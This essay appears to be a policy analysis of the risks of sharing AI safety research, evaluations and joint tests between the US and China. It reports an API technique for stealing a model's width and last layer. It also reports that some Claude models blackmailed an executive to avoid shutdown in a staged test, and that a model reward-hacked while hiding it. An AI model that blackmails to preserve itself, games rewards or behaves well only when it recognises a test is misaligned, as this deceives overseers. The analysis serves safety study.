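W has one row for each token and h columns, where h is the model's width, so each list of scores is a combination of the same h columns. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, whereas a model's width is typically a few thousand.

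Suppose a tiny model has a width of 2 and a vocabulary of four tokens, and the columns of W are (1, 0, 1, 2) and (0, 1, 1, −1). Three prompts that produce the activations (1, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 3) give the scores

(1, 1, 2, 1), (2, 1, 3, 3) and (1, 3, 4, −1)

The last list equals five times the first minus twice the second. Any further prompt will also give some combination of the first two lists. An outsider who saw only the scores could conclude that the width was 2.

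The researchers send a model more random prompts than its width could plausibly be and count the independent directions in its answers. In a real model, rounding errors add faint extra directions, so the researchers look for the point at which the size of the directions drops sharply. They tested this on six models whose width was public, and the estimate was exact or off by one for five. For GPT-2 Small it was 757 instead of 768, because the model was effectively using only 757 of its dimensions.

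Commercial interfaces don't return the full list of scores. OpenAI's gave the log probabilities of the five likeliest tokens and let users add a bias to the scores of tokens they chose. The researchers added a large bias B to four tokens at a time, which pushed them into the top five alongside R, the token that the model would have ranked first. If y stands for the reported log probabilities, then

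zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B

Repeating this across the vocabulary recovers every score relative to R, which is enough for the rest of the method to work.

Finding the width of OpenAI's ada model (1,024) cost about $1, and finding babbage's (2,048) cost about $2. For two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, it cost about $200 and $800. OpenAI had approved the work in advance and confirmed that the widths were right, but asked the researchers not to publish the two for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and they agreed. For less than $20, they also recovered the whole last layer of ada and babbage, up to a mathematical transformation that can't be determined from the outputs alone.

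Width is only a rough guide to a model's size, which also depends on the number of layers. Pythia 6.9B and LLaMA 7B both have a width of 4,096, and LLaMA 65B has 8,192. But GPT-2 XL, with about 1.5 billion parameters, has a width of 1,600, while the slightly smaller Pythia 1.4B has 2,048. A rival that learned the width could better estimate what the model cost to train and run, but would not learn how to build it. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the last layer and no obvious way to extend the method to the rest of the model.

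OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after the researchers warned them. Closing the leak entirely is harder, because versions of the method still work when the interface returns only the top token's probability, or no probabilities at all, though they cost more to run. A developer could also disguise its model's width, as the researchers showed by making GPT-2 Small appear to have a width of 1,024. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) extends the analysis by one layer and finds that outputs can also reveal a narrow bottleneck just beneath the last layer.

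### What findings about a private model add

In its 2026 work, Anthropic published many more details about Claude than anyone could have learned from the interface. The findings relate to several things a rival might want to know.

**Architecture and size.** The researchers measured 25 evenly spaced layers and renumbered them from 0 to 100 so that readers could treat the numbers as percentages. This keeps readers from counting Claude's layers, whether or not Anthropic intended it to. The paper also explains the formula for J_ℓ without needing to give the model's width. It does show roughly how the model divides up its work: the lens gives mostly noise in the first third of the layers, the concepts the model is reasoning with in the middle, and the next word in the last few. The patterns the lens identifies never account for more than a tenth of the variation in the activations. A competing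 engineer would find this interesting but could not use it to work out how many parameters Claude has.

**Training data.** A feature that responds to an unusual kind of document is weak evidence that the model has read many such documents, because web text contains almost everything. Specialised training leaves clearer traces. In one experiment, researchers examined a model that colleagues had trained first on invented documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then with reinforcement learning on real programming problems. When they asked it for a function to check credit card numbers, the lens showed "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" at the start of the answer. These words were already common in the lens output after training on the invented documents, before any reinforcement learning.

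Another model had learned to exploit supposed biases in the reward models used for RLHF, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate, and to hide that it was doing so. The lens showed the words "reward" and "bias" even when the model was asked to multiply 17 by 23. It showed neither word in a comparison model without this training, and the older logit lens found neither in the two cases where researchers tried it. These tests were favourable because developers had planted each tendency deliberately, and ordinary training data would leave a fainter mark. Still, a rival that received layer-by-layer results from a private model might be able to tell that the developer had trained it for a particular purpose.

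The lens showed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had identified a protein's function from its raw sequence and noticed a bug that nobody had pointed out. These findings disclose little, because a rival could learn the same things by testing the released model. The same findings about an unreleased model would disclose its abilities as a test score does, even if the developer had never tested for those abilities.

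Findings can also contain scientific knowledge. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that AI now predicts DNA and protein data better but often relies on patterns that people struggle to understand. He adds that interpretability can help explain them. If researchers published a useful biological principle they had extracted from a private model, a rival would learn it without needing the model.

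**Weaknesses.** Anthropic tested Sonnet 4.5 in a staged scenario where it works as an email assistant and discovers that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut it down. Some earlier Claude models blackmailed the executive in this test, but Sonnet 4.5 never did. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" as the model read the emails. When the researchers suppressed the patterns linked to recognising a test, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. They concluded that its good behaviour may have depended partly on knowing it was being tested.

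By publishing this finding, Anthropic gave competitors and foreign governments reason to discount Sonnet 4.5's results on similar tests. Knowing how a safeguard is represented inside a model can also help someone remove it. But the finding is also a reason for every other developer to suspect that its own tests are too easy to recognise, and a rival's military would be better off knowing that before it relied on such tests. This is perhaps the best example in the field of information that does some harm to the sender's reputation and gives the recipient no capability.

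### Has interpretability made models more capable?

RAND argued in 2025 that discoveries in mechanistic interpretability had "in a few cases" inspired more efficient architectures. It said these architectures are no safer but are easier to build for developers with limited hardware, including Chinese developers under export controls. RAND didn't name the cases, but the most common example is a pair of language model designs, H3 and Hyena, whose papers credit Anthropic's work on induction heads.

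Most language models use attention, a mechanism that draws on all the earlier tokens when processing each new one. In 2022 Anthropic's researchers described induction heads, which are parts of the attention mechanism that complete repeated patterns. If "Marie Curie" appears early in a text and "Marie" appears again later, an induction head attends to the word that followed the first "Marie" and makes "Curie" more likely to come next.

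Attention needs much more computation for long texts because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length. H3, published in December 2022, replaced most attention with a state space model, which carries forward a running summary of the text. Its computation grows in proportion to n log n, where n is the number of tokens. Ignoring constant factors, attention needs about a million steps for 1,000 tokens and H3 about 10,000. For a million tokens, attention needs about a trillion steps and H3 about 20 million, a saving that would help a developer short of chips.

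Interpretability played a fairly small part in the design of H3. Its designers gave earlier state space models simple puzzles, including one based on induction heads, found that they did badly, and designed a layer that could solve them. From the induction heads research, they learned what ability was missing, but not how to supply it. The mathematics came from a separate line of work called HiPPO. The induction heads puzzle only requires a model to complete a repeated pattern, and someone could have written it without looking inside a network. The Hyena design built on H3 and also cited the induction heads research.

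These designs may not have improved the strongest models. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a post on the forum LessWrong, presented H3 as a real example of interpretability research advancing capability. In a reply, apparently by Chan, the commenter said he knew of no such advance that had lasted as models grew. Most attempts to build extra structure into neural networks fail in the same way, and he listed only a few exceptions, such as residual connections and layer normalisation. A commenter on another post, *A rocket interpretability analogy*, warned against relying mainly on the paper that introduces a technique as evidence that the technique is any good.

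Those doubts now look a little too strong for state space models. Mamba, a successor published in December 2023, attracted wide interest, and in 2025 Nvidia released models that combine Mamba layers with attention. Mamba's designers tested it on an induction puzzle, but the design came mainly from research on state space models. It probably would not have arrived much later without the research on induction heads.

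Interpretability gets more credit for capability gains if it is defined more broadly. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* argues that sustained study of attention has led to many fundamental improvements. It refers to work on attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of a model's attention while carrying little information. In 2025 Alibaba's Qwen team reported that adding a small gate to the attention mechanism removed these sinks and improved performance, and Alibaba used the gate in Qwen3-Next. This is a better example than H3 of work that studied a model's internals and also made it more capable. However, Alibaba is a Chinese developer that did this work itself, on its own models, with no safety research to borrow.

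RAND is right that interpretability work can lead to capability gains. Safety-motivated research, which tries to reverse-engineer particular computations, has contributed little to those gains so far. Engineers who look inside models to fix them have gained more, and a ban on sharing safety research would hardly slow them.

### The argument over publishing

The H3 paper helped prompt the 2023 post by Hobbhahn and Chan. They accepted that interpretability had contributed little to capability until then, but found this only partly reassuring. They thought a tool's value for capability was probably proportional to its value for alignment, so the lack of capability gains might show only that the tools were still weak. They also expected a few findings to account for most of the effect, so publishing five minor results without harm would be little evidence that a major one was safe to publish,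 and nobody can withdraw an insight once it is on the internet.

They advised researchers to publish according to risk, and to show foundational insights about neural networks to a few trusted people first. They considered detection techniques such as probes less risky, and another example of a known kind of circuit very low risk. They pointed out that most direct benefits for alignment come from a fairly small community of researchers, who can be reached without a conference paper.

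Several researchers responded in the post itself. One, who signed as Lucius, thought proper alignment would require understanding language models well enough to write one about as good as GPT-2 by hand, without any training. He expected this understanding to bring large capability gains, and wanted confidentiality agreements in place before anyone achieved it. Nate Soares wrote that if he could coordinate everyone by magic, he would have a large community that shared its findings internally and promised not to use them to advance capability.

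Stephen Casper disagreed with the premise, arguing that most techniques that make a model more interpretable also make it perform worse. He suggested researchers should often avoid work that was too dangerous to publish. Nanda thought secrecy would do more damage than leaks, because the field needed many more people, including academics who were enthusiastic about capability. But he thought using interpretability to guide RLHF could easily improve both alignment and capability. A researcher who signed as Richard favoured publishing almost everything.

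Both sides of the debate over publishing interpretability research cited the fact that far more people work on capability than on interpretability. A commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post argued that publishing helps interpretability more because the smaller field gains more from each new result. A commenter on the H3 post argued instead that the larger group would make more use of any discovery. Another reply there objected that if there are already many ways to improve capability, one more adds little, whereas a single workable approach to a hard alignment problem could matter a great deal. Nobody offered data to settle the question, and the answer probably differs between a probe and a new theory of how networks store information.

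One commenter compared interpretability to quantum mechanics, which does not divide neatly into separate branches for reactors and bombs. If the comparison holds, the most valuable interpretability findings will be the hardest to share safely with a rival. Findings like Anthropic's on test awareness are a counterexample, because they are important for safety but offer little help in building a stronger model.

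The debate was about publishing to the whole world, and the arguments in favour apply less well to a private exchange between two governments. Publication attracts new researchers, lets outsiders find mistakes and improves the software. 1a3orn, a writer quoted by another commenter, argued that tools become good because thousands of people use and repair them. He accepted that open tools would bring some capabilities forward, perhaps by six months over five years, but thought this was worth it if everyone could then look inside their models. A confidential exchange would also bring some capabilities forward, with few of these benefits.

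Soares's closed community would also be hard to extend to a rival state. It depends on members keeping a promise not to use what they learn to advance capability, and no outsider can check what a laboratory's engineers had in mind when they changed an architecture. A finding that is safe to give a rival without such a promise is usually safe to publish, and publishing it would do more good. Private channels make most sense when the danger comes from third parties, as with a flaw in a widely used model that criminals could exploit before its developer fixes it.

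## When a test for a dangerous capability helps to build it

Testing is the only kind of safety work the American government has publicly said it expects to exchange with China. It may also be among the easiest to misuse. RAND argued in 2025 that a test of how well a model can help with cyberattacks could also help someone train a model to carry them out. Bucknall and colleagues worry that a numerical score for a dangerous skill would guide anyone trying to build that skill. Neither offered data. Experiments published since support the worry much more for some parts of a test than for others.

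### The parts of a test

A dangerous-capability evaluation has five parts.

| Part | What it is | What a developer who wanted the capability could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | An account of who might use a model to do harm, how, and what now stops them | Decide which skills to train first |
| Tasks | Questions, or problems to solve in a simulated environment | Train on them |
| Grader | The answer key, program or person that scores each attempt | Use the score as a reward in training, or to track progress |
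| Elicitation | Prompts, tools and extra training that bring out a model's best performance | Apply it to its own models |
| Threshold | The score at which a developer or government must act | Very little |

The same model can get very different scores if any of these parts changes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda that more than 100 participants from 13 countries helped to revise, therefore recommends that evaluators report the task, the elicitation procedure and the criteria for success alongside the result. Two governments that wanted to compare results would have to exchange these details as well as the scores.

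Thresholds are the easiest part to share, and the Singapore agenda suggests that companies and governments may want to share them even with competitors. A threat model is more useful to a builder because it identifies the missing skill. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous someone else could make the company's gpt-oss model once its parameters were published, so they first trained it for biology and cyberattacks themselves. Early tests showed that it was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, and they generated extra training data for that skill. The model still fell short of the experts afterwards, so knowing which skill to work on was not enough to close the gap.

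### Tasks as training material

Many cyber tests use capture-the-flag challenges, which come from contests for people learning computer security. The designer hides a short piece of text, the flag, in a deliberately flawed program or an encrypted file, and finding it solves the challenge. Because a computer can check the answer immediately, the challenges work well both as tests and as training tasks for reinforcement learning.

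Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács (2025), in *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges*, wrote software that generates capture-the-flag cryptography puzzles in almost unlimited numbers. They trained a small open-weight model, Llama-3.1-8B, on the easy ones. It earned 1 point for the right flag, 0.5 for code that ran without errors, 0.2 for a correctly written request to run code and 0.1 for an answer in the right format. Training took about 8,000 attempts on a single graphics processor and raised the share of unseen easy puzzles the model solved at least once in eight tries from 35% to 88%. The model also improved on two outside tests, one of which includes other kinds of security puzzle. Much of the gain came from using its tools properly.

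Harder puzzles did not work as training material because the model hardly ever found the flag and settled into collecting the points for format and syntax. A grader that gives credit for intermediate steps might solve this problem. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Vízner and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source grader of this kind, built for evaluation, with checkpoints on the way to each flag. Evaluators learn more from it than from a pass or fail, but a developer could also reward the same checkpoints in training.

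Converting existing challenges into training material also takes little time. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes software that set up 658 public challenges in less than six minutes, an average of half a second each. An expert can take up to an hour to set up one. The researchers had two stronger Chinese models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Coder, attempt the challenges, and trained smaller models to imitate 486 of the successful runs. The average score of a 32-billion-parameter model on three separate security tests rose from 22.0% to 31.9%. Some of that gain came from the stronger models' solutions rather than from the tasks themselves. The researchers acknowledge that their approach makes it easier to train capable hacking agents.

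Wallace and colleagues got much less from the same kind of material. They trained gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag challenges with the reinforcement learning methods that OpenAI uses for its reasoning models. The model's score on unseen professional-level challenges rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error. In simulated networks, where it had to chain many steps, it solved nothing without hints.

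This is probably because gpt-oss had already received extensive training as an agent. It mostly failed in ways that had little to do with security, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too early on a promising approach, and more security puzzles didn't fix those failures. A leading Chinese laboratory is much closer to OpenAI's position than to that of a team training a small model, so a few hundred shared tasks would probably add little to its best models. They would help a weaker third party more if it got hold of them. But gpt-oss is a 2025 model, and a newer one without those general weaknesses might learn more from the tasks.

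In biology, scores on many tests rose substantially. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on several published test sets, including part of WMDP, the hazardous-knowledge benchmark on which more capable models look less safe. But they attribute most of the gain to training the model to stop refusing and to search the web more effectively. On one set of questions, the released model scored zero only because it refused to answer. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that even the retrained model stayed below the level the company calls "High" in both biology and cyber. Chinese open-weight models were among those that already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss on most of the biology tests.

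These experiments show that test tasks can serve as training material, but the researchers mainly used tasks that were already public or that they had made. Nobody has published a measurement of what a competitor gained from a government's or a laboratory's private test. The claim that sharing such a test would improve a rival's models is an inference from these experiments, and the OpenAI result suggests that the improvement could be small.

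Even if training on the shared tasks barely improved the rival's models, the sender would have a weaker test of those models, whether or not the rival trained on the tasks deliberately. A deception detector becomes weaker in the same way when a developer trains against it.

### Elicitation raises performance directly

A developer has to run a training programme to benefit from test tasks, but it can apply an elicitation technique to a finished model the day it learns the technique. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's description of elicitation as "applying capability enhancing techniques", which include training the model on the skill being tested.

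Some of these techniques change scores a great deal. Muzsai and colleagues tested models with and without the ability to run Python code. Zhuo and colleagues added to the model's prompt a human-written solution to a challenge, with the flag removed.

| Technique | Model and test | Score without | Score with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running code | o3, cryptography puzzles | 32% | 92% |
| Running code | GPT-4.1, cryptography puzzles | 26% | 34% |
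| Written solution as a hint | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, security challenges | 36.2% | 46.4% |
| Written solution as a hint | Qwen3-14B, security challenges | 12.9% | 21.1% |

The first two rows count a puzzle as solved if the model succeeded at least once in eight tries. By the stricter measure of five successes in eight, o3 rose only from 20% to 38%. The runs with code also allowed twice as much text, and the shorter limit had cut off o3's reasoning in the runs without it, so access to code doesn't explain the whole jump.

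Elicitation can also matter more than the choice of model. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, that changing the elicitation method affected results on certain agent tasks much more than changing the model version did. Other attempts at elicitation have added little. Besides using reinforcement learning, Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to imitate a stronger model's successful runs and had it choose the best of several possible next steps. None of the extra methods they tried for cyber tasks added more than four percentage points.

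The large gains in the table came from techniques that every serious laboratory already knows. An American official who advised a Chinese developer to let its models run code, or to prompt them to "think step by step", would now transfer no capability. A laboratory should worry about sharing a technique that nobody else has found. Such techniques probably exist, since *The Elicitation Game* notes that people have repeatedly drawn out abilities that a model already had, sometimes long after its release. A rival that received one could improve all its existing models at very little cost.

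The first edition of *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treated some research on testing for dangerous capabilities as an area of mutual interest, but warned that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities "could be sensitive to share". The matching passage in the 2026 edition leaves out the warning. It calls better tests a shared global interest and says that work on them may be critical within several months.

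Leaving elicitation out of an exchange makes the shared test much weaker. Suppose a model has a dangerous skill, and each attempt with a particular method draws it out with probability q. The chance that n independent attempts all fail is

(1 − q)ⁿ

Suppose evaluators use the same tasks and grader with either weak or strong elicitation. With weak elicitation, a model that has the skill might pass 1% of attempts, so 50 attempts would all fail about 61% of the time. With strong elicitation, it might pass 10% of attempts, and 50 would all fail about 0.5% of the time. If the evaluators initially thought the model was equally likely to have or lack the skill, and a model without the skill never passes, then after 50 failures they should put the chance that it has the skill at about 38% with weak elicitation and about 0.5% with strong elicitation.

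To measure how often a test detects a dangerous skill, evaluators need a model known to have that skill. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calls this a positive control, by analogy with laboratory science. It adds that the estimate will be too high if the model under test behaves differently because it recognises the test. A government that wanted to show a rival that its test worked would therefore need a dangerous model to try it on, and would be very unlikely to hand that model over. Publishing the test's success rate instead would reveal that the government had such a model.

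One option is to do as Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI did, and publish the general method and the scores but withhold the finer details and the retrained model. They judged that an outline would help other evaluators more than it would help an attacker.

### Knowledge inside the questions

Some tests would be sensitive even if the recipient never trained a model, because the questions and answers can contain knowledge that governments keep secret. State evaluators are the most likely to write such questions. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, lists access to national security expertise as an advantage state evaluators have over other testers.

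The answer key may be more sensitive than the questions. In a multiple-choice test, the key is just a list of letters. *Early insights from developing question answer evaluations for frontier AI* explains that open-ended questions give a much fuller picture of what a model knows, but are hard to write and to grade automatically. One common solution is to give the grader a detailed description of a good answer. If the question is about a weapon, that description is the part a rival would want to steal.

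Good tests also tend to use unpublished material, because a model might look up anything else. For one of OpenAI's biology tests, experts wrote out laboratory procedures that they had used and that were not available online, then added an error for the model to diagnose. The test has 52 procedures with three questions on each. It measures practical laboratory skill and isn't explicitly about weapons. A government laboratory that used the same approach for weapons work would be writing down know-how that it has spent decades protecting, so a better test would be harder to share.

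Cyber tests have a similar problem, but it can fade with time. A puzzle from an old student contest reveals nothing, but a task based on a real flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about would give the recipient a usable weapon, at least until the maker fixed the flaw and users installed the fix. Knowledge about a pathogen doesn't become obsolete in this way. Evaluators also want simulated networks to resemble those of real companies and power grids, but the closer the resemblance, the more the recipient learns about the real networks.

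The difficulty of the tasks also reveals how capable the sender's models are. Evaluators have little use for a test that all their models pass or all fail, so a new test is usually about as hard as the sender's best models can manage. A rival could run it on its own models and roughly estimate how they compare.

The concern that a classified test question could help an enemy rests entirely on argument, because nobody can publish an experiment on how much it would help. It is still the most solid concern about tests, because it doesn't depend on assumptions about how models learn. Governments already protect the same information when it appears in a manual.

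### From pathogens to statistics

Biology and cyber tests are both high-risk, but for partly different reasons. Cyber tasks and graders are easy to reuse in training because a computer can check whether an attack on a simulated network worked. Biology tests are harder to train on because a computer can't check whether a laboratory experiment would have worked, but a reader could do more harm with their content.

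The risk is much lower when a better score means a safer model. Bucknall and colleagues point out that developers may try to raise their scores on a difficult benchmark, which is dangerous if the benchmark measures hacking but could be useful if it measures safety. Their main low-risk example is a test for false or biased content. A rival that trained on it would get a model that made fewer false claims, and the questions don't require secret information. Each country could also supply expertise in its own languages. The obstacle is that the two governments disagree about which claims are false. A Chinese test based on official guidance would mark some accurate answers about Tiananmen Square as errors.

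Work on the reliability of tests gives away even less. One topic is contamination, which occurs when test questions get into a model's training data and raise its score. Both countries need ways to detect contamination, and these have no obvious use in building a weapon.

American and Chinese evaluators could also share statistical methods. Muzsai and colleagues tested models on 50 verified puzzles. If a model solves half of such a set, its score has a standard error of about seven percentage points, so two equally good models could easily score ten points apart by chance. Evaluators from both countries could agree on how many tasks a test needs and how to report the uncertainty without discussing any particular task. Bucknall and colleagues also see little risk in sharing general evaluation software, such as Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, which runs tests but doesn't have to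 contain sensitive ones.

These topics would make both countries' results more trustworthy, but they don't cover the dangers that led the governments to talk. Sheehan thinks the two countries can go further and share approaches to testing whether a model can discover new pathogens or deliberately evade human control. He calls such discussions "delicate but doable". He accepts that in some areas, working out how to test for a capability is close to working out how to build it. His rule of thumb about safety and capability gains is meant to keep discussions of the first from becoming discussions of the second. RAND is more cautious and would rather avoid technical subjects altogether.

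Sheehan's two examples probably belong on different sides of his line. A detailed pathogen test is dangerous to share because of what it contains. Tests for evading control look more promising, because neither government wants a model that escapes its operators. They still carry some risk, since an agent that can hide from its operators could also hide inside an enemy's network. Stopping this behaviour and exploiting it would require the same tasks, but both states share the aim of stopping it.

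If direct technical exchange proves too risky, Sheehan would shift the discussion to broader approaches to testing. Officials might then discuss which dangers each country tests for, and at what point before release, without sharing tasks or elicitation methods. That would avoid most of the capability transfer, but it would not help a laboratory with weak elicitation improve. The laboratory's tests would keep producing reassuring results, and its government could sincerely tell the other side that its models were safe even if they were not.

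## What each side can learn or steal in a joint test

Two governments could test a model together, with one side supplying the model and the other the questions. This would let them compare their testing without swapping tasks or elicitation methods, and neither would have to hand over parameters or an answer key. But their staff would be in contact for weeks, and each side would pick up information that the agreement didn't cover.

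Suppose a Chinese government institute tests an American laboratory's newest closed model, one whose parameters the laboratory keeps private, a few weeks before its release. The model runs on the laboratory's servers in the United States, and the Chinese evaluators send it questions over the internet. The tester and the developer can both learn from the test. The host state, here the United States, can also learn from it by demanding the developer's records or monitoring the evaluators itself.

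### From set-up to report

Allies have already run a test much like this. The American and British AI safety institutes examined OpenAI's o1 model in biology, cyberattacks and software development before its release (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Each institute ran its own tests, and the two helped each other improve their methods and interpret the findings. The table shows similar steps for the American–Chinese example.

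| Step | What the tester could learn | What the developer could learn | What the host state could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing what to test | That a new model exists, roughly when it will come out, and which dangers its maker takes seriously | Which dangers the foreign government takes seriously | Which foreign institute and officials are in charge |
| Opening access | How the interface works, with its limits and faults | The evaluators' names, accounts, network addresses and working hours | Whether any of those names appear in its intelligence files |
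| Adjusting the tools | Which prompts and tools get the most out of the model | The tester's elicitation methods | How skilled the foreign evaluators are |
| Running the tasks | What the model does without its public safeguards | The text of the tasks | Which weapons, pathogens or computer systems the foreign government asks about |
| Reading the results | How the model went about each task, step by step | What puzzled the evaluators, if they ask follow-up questions | Which outside experts the evaluators call in |
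| Writing the report | Which findings the developer disputes | How strictly the tester grades and what alarms it | What the foreign government prefers not to publish |

The version of o1 that the institutes tested lacked some of the safeguards OpenAI planned for the public version. Evaluators need such access so that refusals don't hide what a model can do. This access also lets them see and store answers that customers would not get. When British evaluators tested an earlier model, o1-preview, its answers could include a warning that a hacking technique it had recommended might set off a network's alarms, and advice on how to avoid that.

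Testers also learn how finished the product is. The early version of o1 had trouble calling software tools and formatting its output, so the institutes rewrote their prompts and added simple ways to recover from errors. They tested the changes on practice tasks, ran the full set, fixed more problems and ran it again. A rival doing the same work would learn the new model's weaknesses before launch and keep the prompts that worked best. The developer could shorten the access to prevent this, but the results would then be less informative. UK AISI said that it didn't have enough time to find the upper limit of o1's abilities.

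The other side can learn a good deal about the tester from its questions. UK AISI used 47 hacking challenges. Fifteen came from a public contest, and experts wrote the other 32 privately, partly to capture specific ways someone might misuse a model. If a model runs on its developer's servers, the text of every private challenge passes through them. Even the published report lists nine skills that UK AISI considers relevant to cyber risk, including knowledge of critical national infrastructure, and grades difficulty on a scale that ends at a "well-resourced nation state". Only two challenges reached expert level and none went higher, so a foreign reader could conclude that Britain's automated tests in 2024 stopped well short of the attacks that states carry out.

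A Chinese institute would reveal more than that to an American developer. If it kept asking about one pathogen, or one make of power-station controller, the developer and then the American government could infer that Chinese officials feared such an attack or already knew how to carry one out. The institute could limit the damage by grading the answers in China, so the developer never saw the answer key. It could also mix in decoy questions, though that would make the test longer.

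An American laboratory in a joint test should also expect Chinese security officials to read whatever its model writes, and the Chinese institute should expect the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs America's electronic eavesdropping, to read its questions. The people best able to judge whether an AI-written attack is dangerous tend to be people who plan or repel attacks for a living. Specialists from the NSA and from CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, read transcripts of o1's attempts and judged how realistic the challenges were.

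The final report can be quite uninformative, and UK AISI chose not to publish its biology findings at all. Reports can also contain small mistakes. The summary of the cyber results gives o1 a 46% success rate on challenges at the level of a cybersecurity apprentice, but a later page gives 36%. The first figure is probably right, because solving six of the 13 challenges is 46% and no whole number comes to 36%. Allies can settle a question like this with a phone call, but a rival that doubted the number would ask for the transcripts, which contain far more information.

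### How much access partners have given

The international network of AI safety institutes, which began work in November 2024, avoided most of these problems by testing a published model. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China did not join. The first exercise used Meta's Llama 3.1, which any member could download, and tested its general knowledge, its tendency to invent facts and its performance in several languages. Members ran the tests with Britain's Inspect software and Singapore's Moonshot. No member had to give another access to its servers, and the test questions were not secret.

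The competitors OpenAI and Anthropic went a little further in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's models and published the results. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) explains that both companies tested only public models through the ordinary developer interface, although each relaxed some external safety filters for the other. Anthropic could not use any test that depended on reading the private reasoning of OpenAI's models. OpenAI (2025) printed passages of Claude's reasoning in its report, so OpenAI saw more than Anthropic did, even though the arrangement was reciprocal.

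The joint test showed Anthropic that OpenAI's o3 was aligned as well as Anthropic's own models or better, and that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help with misuse. OpenAI learned that Claude refused as many as 70% of the questions in a test for invented facts. OpenAI also gave information away, because one of its tests replayed conversations in which human attackers had looked for weaknesses in particular OpenAI models. Sending these conversations to Claude put them on Anthropic's servers, where Anthropic could in principle have studied them. This probably mattered little between two American companies, but a military that did the same would be giving its rival a list of attacks known to work on its own systems.

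On 1 August 2025, before the two companies had published their joint test results, Anthropic cut OpenAI off from Claude because OpenAI's engineers had used Claude's coding tools ahead of the launch of GPT-5. Anthropic's terms forbid using Claude to develop competing products. OpenAI replied that it was doing industry-standard benchmarking and safety work, according to *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025). The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach* adds that OpenAI had compared Claude with its own models on coding and writing as well as on dangerous content, and that Anthropic promised to keep access open for benchmarking and safety evaluations. Techzine (2025) reported that both companies said the dispute had nothing to do with the joint test, and there is no reason to doubt them. Still, the same account can be used for both safety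 comparisons and product development, and the model's developer may see little difference in the queries.

There has been less contact with Chinese testing bodies. China set up a counterpart to the safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in February 2025. That September the American institute, by then renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published an evaluation of several DeepSeek models. The institute didn't need DeepSeek's help because the company had published the models' parameters. The announcements that followed the presidents' meetings in September and November 2026 do not mention a joint test.

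| Test | Model | Access | What stayed out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| US AISI and UK AISI, 2024 | o1, before release | Limited period, without all the public safeguards | Britain's biology results, for everyone outside the project |
| International network, 2024 | Llama 3.1, already published | Anyone could download it | Meta's training data |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025 | Models already on sale | Developer interface with some filters relaxed | Parameters, unreleased models and the private reasoning of OpenAI's models |
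| American institute on DeepSeek, 2025 | Already published | Downloaded without DeepSeek's help | Anything DeepSeek had not released |

Only close allies with a long history of sharing intelligence tested an unreleased model. The United States and China could copy the network's exercise on open-weight models with almost no risk, but both governments worry most about unreleased models.

### Copying a model by questioning it

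The threat American officials talk about most is distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones. Chinese companies are accused of doing this to American models, secretly and on a huge scale.

Anthropic made the first detailed claim of 2026 in February, when it said that three Chinese laboratories had conducted more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 accounts (IBTimes UK, *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*). It linked more than 3.4 million of these to Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models. In July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to develop Kimi K3. Moonshot said K3's gains came from its own changes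 to the architecture, and China's commerce ministry accused Washington of "AI hegemonism" (TechCentral, *Beijing warns of retaliation over US threats to Chinese AI firms*). Researchers interviewed by Shen (2026) pointed to a lack of evidence (*AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

American agencies widened the charge in September. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. It describes distillation as the core of their development strategy and says they acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". The companies allegedly hid behind proxy services, resellers and shared subscriptions. China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless, saying that developers everywhere use distillation,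 including American ones, and that Washington was applying a double standard (Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry may have a point about the double standard. According to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026), the South China Morning Post claims that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for one of its models.

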